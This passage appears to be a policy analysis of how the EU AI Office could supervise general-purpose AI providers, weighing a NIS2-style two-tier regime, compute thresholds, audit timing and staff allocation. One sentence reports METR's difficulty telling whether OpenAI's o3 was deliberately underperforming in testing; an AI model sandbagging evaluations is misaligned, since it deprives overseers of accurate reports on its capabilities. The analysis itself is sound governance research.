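Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point in an article that Soares quotes. He called the requests a necessary first step but argued that they were not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

The missing RubyGems report is good evidence for the critics. Asking companies in writing how many incidents have happened is an improvement, because a company risks a fine for a false answer. But the Office still needs another source of information to detect a false answer.

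The Commission's public replies have been more general than the criticism. Asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Virkkunen has said the Commission is ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply. The Commission can also fairly point out that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered inadequate and demanded more.

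That answers the criticism that the Office was too trusting, but not the concern about verification, because the demand produced more statements from the same two companies. The implementing regulation gives the Office a way to check those statements, but according to the spokesperson's December statement, it had so far only asked questions in both cases.

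## Whether the NIS2 split would suit general-purpose AI models

Under a NIS2-style split, the AI Office would audit every provider of a systemic-risk model at regular intervals and could also carry out random checks. It would act against a provider of ordinary models only when it had evidence, an indication or information suggesting a breach. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act would stay as they are, so the two groups of providers would differ in both duties and supervision.

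For systemic-risk models, the split would mostly require the Office to commit to using its existing powers proactively. Articles 91 and 92 already let it question these providers and test their models without a trigger, though they don't mention office visits or staff interviews, which a NIS2 audit could include. For ordinary models, the split would remove a power, because the Office can currently ask any provider for its documentation at any time. The Office could adopt a policy of not using that power, or lawmakers could amend the Act to remove it.

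### The case for it

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and the AI Office has to compete for them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's budget of €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. An expert who spends a month testing a translation model has a month less to test models that can break into computer systems.

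Some harm from the most capable models would also be irreversible. If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, a fine can't undo the release. A check that finds the weak security before the theft is therefore far more useful than even a perfect investigation after it.

The split would also spare small providers yearly audits. In a company with twelve employees, each audit might take up several weeks for the only engineer who understands the training data, and most audits would probably find little.

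The AI Act's own duties also support the split. One duty for all models is to publish a summary of the training data, and anyone can check whether a provider has done so. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them properly and protect them against theft, which outsiders can't check. The duties that most need an inspector therefore apply mainly to systemic-risk models.

### Shavell's four factors

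Shavell's factors were about choosing between safety rules and lawsuits, but they also help here, because reactive supervision shares the main weakness of lawsuits.

| Factor | Systemic-risk models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer, but it may be very unsure | The developer, usually with more confidence |
| Could the company pay for the harm? | Often not, in the worst cases | More often, though some providers are tiny |
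| Would it face a lawsuit? | Unlikely for misuse that is hard to trace | More likely over copyright or a faulty product |
| What does routine supervision cost? | A lot per company, but there are few companies | Less per company, but most checks would find little |

Developers know more about their models than a supervisor does, which is normally a reason to leave decisions to them, but this reason is weaker for new capabilities. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A supervisor that saw similar evidence from several developers might notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

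The largest developers can pay very large fines. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But a cyberattack that shut down hospitals in several countries could cost more than most developers own. A small start-up with a systemic-risk model might not be able to pay even the €15 million maximum that applies to companies with low turnover.

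Lawsuits are a more realistic threat over copyright than over safety. A publisher knows which books it owns and can afford a lawyer, but a hospital hit by ransomware will probably never learn which model, if any, helped to write it.

The four factors fairly clearly favour proactive supervision of the upper class. They give some support to reactive supervision of the lower class, provided that its models really are less dangerous.

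### Dozens of providers instead of thousands

The workload argument for two levels of supervision is much weaker for the AI Office, which probably has only dozens of providers to supervise, than for a NIS2 authority with thousands of organisations. The Office sent its August questions about copyright to about 30 providers, but only to those with something missing, so the total must be higher.

There are so few providers that the Office could write to each of them once a year, so there is much less reason to supervise the lower class only reactively. The Office would also usually have something to check, because most providers must keep technical documentation ready, which NIS2 does not generally require of important entities. Openly released ordinary models are exempt from that duty, and for these the Office could check little more than the copyright policy and training summary.

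There are few enough providers that the Office can decide how much time each one deserves without excluding a whole class in advance, though supervising them still isn't easy.

If courts or the Commission began treating hundreds of companies as providers because they modify existing models, the workload argument would regain much of its force.

### Companies and models

A NIS2 authority that inspects a hospital can look at its backups, suppliers and management together. The AI Act places individual models in its systemic-risk class, but some of the risks come from elsewhere in the company that develops them.

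Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large AI developers as companies. In one of their examples, a foreign government steals a powerful training method that a developer failed to guard, then builds its own models without access to the developer's weights. In another, a company has a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. A supervisor that examined each model separately could miss what they might do together.

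Their illustrative law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do and is easier for generalist officials to follow. The threshold would also exclude small companies.

It would also exclude dangerous small companies. A start-up could build a very capable model for far less than $1 billion by improving an openly released one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds based on company size also include huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version largely avoids this problem by counting only spending on advanced AI.

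The AI Act could keep its classes and still adopt the company-wide approach. Once a developer had one systemic-risk model, the Office could supervise the whole developer, including its smaller models and its internal security. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a mixed design like this, in which a model triggers rules about the company. This design would suit NIS2-style audits better than a strict model-by-model approach. But Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models, so an auditor who found poor testing of a small model might have no breach to report.

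### Why a low-computation model may be dangerous

The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but somebody first has to notice it.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from many tests on a single scale and found higher rates, though broadly consistent with earlier work.

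If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a developer can match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations after n years with:

10²⁵ ÷ gⁿ operations

| Years later | If efficiency doubles each year | If it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² |

Negotiators agreed on the two classes in December 2023. At these rates, a developer could now match the performance of a model that was at the threshold at that time with between 1/8 and about 1/200 of the computation.

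The new model may still be in the right class, because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones available, and those have improved a great deal since 2023. But a definition that changes as the best models improve may let a model drop out of the upper class while it can still help someone make a biological weapon.

Current frontier models are also closer to the threshold than many people had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than ten times the EU threshold. At the efficiency rates above, another developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using fewer than 10²⁵ operations 15 to 40 months later. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on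 the forum LessWrong, drew a similar lesson for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since capable models that need less computation could be trained in more places.

Specialised models are another problem, because the amount of computation used to train them can be a poor measure of some of their dangers. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of the type of data it takes in and produces. ESM3 would first have to count as a general-purpose model, which is not obvious for a model built for biology.

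*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways a developer can reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computation when it answers questions.

The threshold can also cover too many models. The computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so more developers behind the frontier will exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If the Commission raises the threshold to exclude their models, it will also exclude more of the efficient models.

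### Who checks the classification

The most serious problem for a NIS2-style split is that the developer supplies the computation figure that determines its class. An authority can check a food company's headcount and turnover against its payroll records and published accounts. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify how much computation a developer used, or whether it disclosed all its training runs.

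Suppose a developer uses 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model but reports 9 × 10²⁴. Under the split, the model would enter the lower class, where the Office would need a trigger before asking questions. The false report would therefore make it harder for the Office to check the figure. Under the Act as it stands, the Office can ask for the training records without suspecting anything.

The developer would also have a strong motive to seek the lower class, where it would escape both routine checks and the Article 55 duties. It might have legal arguments for that classification as well. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the higher class under Article 51 only if it also poses systemic risk as the Act defines it elsewhere.

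The threshold is still useful. The *California Report* notes that developers can estimate computation before they build a model, that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and that data centres may be able to verify it. The report recommends against using the threshold alone, but other measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replied that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

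A sensible version of the split would therefore let the Office check any model's classification without a trigger, even if it needed one for everything else.

### Capabilities that arrive after release

A model can improve quickly without further training, whereas a hospital rarely grows much larger in a short time. A company may connect the model to new tools, run many copies together or give it more time to work on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1 does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. *Beyond Training* finds that the EU threshold does not include the computation used for this extra thinking.

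A yearly audit would fit these changes badly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that parts of an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose three rhythms:

- yearly or half-yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and security;
- reviews after events such as a training run, a release or an incident;
- continuous automated monitoring of things that change fastest, such as how a model responds through its programming interface.

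A review prompted by a model's release would still be ex ante supervision, even without a fixed schedule, because a release is not a sign of a breach. Such reviews would probably be more useful to the AI Office than regular audits like those in NIS2, because developers release new models at irregular intervals and may replace one before its yearly audit is due.

Open release makes timing even more important. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. A year between audits is almost four times as long. The Office can't recall copies already downloaded. For open models in the upper class, one check just before release is therefore more useful than several afterwards.

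The same point weakens the case for supervising the lower class of models only reactively. If an ordinary model turns out to be dangerous once users have added tools, the first evidence that would trigger supervision may come after thousands of people have copied it.

### Models used only inside a company

Reactive supervision depends on signs that something is wrong, and a model with no outside users produces very few. No customer can complain about it, and no downstream company can notice an error in its documentation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

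In the deterrence formula, s would be close to zero for such a model. The chance of detection then depends almost entirely on inspections:

d = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − r) = r

Published measurements can help, but the company still produces them. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR's November assessment shows the value and limits of such access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. An official inspector could have an advantage because the AI Office can use confidential evidence without publishing it. A company's worry about competitors would then justify secure handling but not a refusal of access.

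The split would help with internal models at companies that already have a systemic-risk model. It would not help with a developer that offered only ordinary models to the public while secretly using a far stronger one in its own research. The developer should notify the Commission of the stronger model, but if it didn't, the AI Office would have to rely on a whistleblower. If lawyers are right that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing, even a routine audit might not be able to examine them.

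### What industry, civil society and researchers want

None of the main participants in this debate appears to have proposed copying the NIS2 split. They mostly disagree about how thorough checks should be and who should carry them out.

In its April response to the draft rules for evaluating models, the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) wanted the Commission to test models through their programming interfaces where possible and to seek deeper access only as a last resort. It also opposed letting the Commission switch off a provider's logs, because they help protect the model and meet other legal duties. It warned that an expert who tested several competitors' models might leak trade secrets between them.

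Industry won some smaller concessions. The draft gave providers 14 days to answer preliminary findings, and CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks. The final regulation allows at least 21 days. It also lets providers object to an expert, which the draft had not formally allowed. But the Commission kept the provisions on deeper access, power over logs and interim measures, which CCIA Europe wanted to delete.

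The concern about leaks applies particularly to routine audits, because if only a few dozen people can test frontier models, the same experts will visit competing companies year after year. Strict confidentiality rules and secure testing rooms would address much of this risk. Making model access a last resort would be a poor remedy, because inspectors who must first try to get their answers from documents can't make random checks.

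Uuk (2026) responded to the same draft for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He supported the power to switch off logs and wanted evaluators to test a version of the model without its safeguards as well as the finished product. He cited METR's warning that it could not reliably tell from its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 whether the model was deliberately underperforming. He also asked for more time to evaluate systemic-risk models.

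Uuk asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default, because a company that builds on a model could face higher prices or lose access if its supplier learned of the complaint. This protection matters more for ordinary models. They would be supervised reactively, so fewer complaints would give the regulator fewer reasons to investigate.

According to Uuk's newsletter, the open letter of November 2026 called for the EU to verify claims, including those about computing use and evaluation results. Checks on computing use would help solve the classification problem. The demand also fits poorly with a trigger requirement, because often nobody has questioned the claims that most need checking.

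Researchers disagree about whether public officials should do most of this work. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do much of the checking. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out the two highest levels. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

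Private audits would reduce the Office's workload, but they would create the same conflict of interest that researchers found among pollution auditors in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for urgent work on alternatives to companies choosing and paying their own auditors. The Office could avoid much of the conflict by assigning auditors itself and charging providers a standard fee, though it would probably need new legislation to charge the fee.

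CCIA Europe does not mention NIS2. Christoph's main precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission supervises large online platforms. Uuk looks to the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan look to American financial regulation. Brundage and colleagues draw on several industries, including financial auditing. These are reasonable choices, since the AI Office's task is more like the Commission's supervision of a few large platforms than a national authority's supervision of thousands of factories.

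### Four possible designs

The NIS2 split would concentrate nearly all the Office's effort on systemic-risk models. It is simple and would give small providers the most relief, but nobody would routinely look for misclassified models.

A second design would add spot checks on ordinary models. Each year the Office could pick a few providers at random, ask for their documentation and training records, and compare these with the published summary. It could test a model if the documents were insufficient. Most small providers would not be checked in a given year, but none could know this in advance.

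The euro area's banking rules suggest a third design, in which smaller firms get less frequent routine checks instead of none. The European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets, and national authorities supervise the rest. Small banks get simpler and less frequent reviews than large ones, but they are reviewed even when there is no sign of trouble. The AI Office could review each ordinary provider every four years. A fixed cycle would ensure that every provider is reviewed, but a provider that has just passed could be less careful for a while, and several generations of models come out in four years.

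The last design would audit every provider each year. Hungary does something similar under its cybersecurity law, with audits of most companies every two years. This design would be the most likely to find a misclassified model, but it would also take the most time away from the models that can do the most harm. Small providers would pay for audits that seldom found anything important.

### An illustrative allocation of staff time

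An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake in choosing among these designs. In it, the AI Office supervises 10 providers of systemic-risk models and 40 providers of ordinary ones, and its safety unit can spend 2,000 staff days a year on checks without a trigger. That is the working time of about ten of the unit's 40 or so people.

The other assumptions are:

- A full audit of a systemic-risk provider takes 200 staff days and finds a hidden breach 60% of the time.
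- A document check of an ordinary provider takes 20 days and finds a hidden breach half the time.
- The chance that a signal exposes a hidden breach in a given year is 10% in the upper class and 5% in the lower.

In the formula d = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r), r is now the chance that a provider gets a check multiplied by the chance that the check finds the breach. If the Office audits nine of the ten systemic-risk providers, r is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, and the chance of detection is:

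d = 1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.54) = 58.6%

| Design | Audits of systemic-risk providers a year | Checks of ordinary providers a year | Detection, systemic-risk | Detection, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 split | 10 | 0 | 64% | 5% |
| Split plus random checks | 9 | 10 | 58.6% | 16.9% |
| Every ordinary provider once in four years | 9 | 10 | 58.6% | 16.9% on average |
| Yearly checks for all | 6 | 40 | 42.4% | 52.5% |

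Giving up one audit of a systemic-risk provider frees enough resources for ten checks on other providers. This lowers the detection rate among systemic-risk providers by about five percentage points and more than triples it among the others.

The value of that trade depends on how much harm breaches do. If breaches were equally common in both classes, the ten checks would be worthwhile on detection alone unless a breach by a systemic-risk provider did more than about nine times as much harm as one by a provider in the other class. It might well do so, and the plain NIS2 split could therefore be better on that measure.

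Deterrence, however, favours some random checks on ordinary providers, because the first few checks there deter more than the tenth audit in the systemic-risk class. Suppose an ordinary provider saves €1 million a year by keeping false records and risks a €10 million fine. Its expected fine is €500,000 under the NIS2 split, which is less than it saves, but about €1.7 million with random checks. Suppose a systemic-risk provider saves €20 million by skimping on its tests and risks a €100 million fine. With random checks, its expected fine falls from €64 million to €58.6 million, which is still far more than it saves.

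Random checks and a four-year cycle cost the same and have the same average chance of detection. Under the cycle, the Office would check every ordinary provider within four years. Under random selection, it would miss about 32% of them in that time, but a provider it had just checked would be as likely as any other to be checked the next year. Random checks therefore deter better, while the cycle is better at finding providers that have misunderstood the rules. The Office could combine them by drawing most names at random and adding any provider it had not checked for five years.

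The result depends heavily on the number of providers. With 400 ordinary providers instead of 40, ten random checks would raise the chance of detection from 5% to only 6.2%. The Office would then be in much the same position as a NIS2 authority, and it would make more sense to supervise most of the lower class reactively.

With 40 providers, the Office could avoid the choice shown in the table by hiring one more qualified person. The ten random checks take 200 staff days, so with that hire it could make them and still audit all ten systemic-risk providers.
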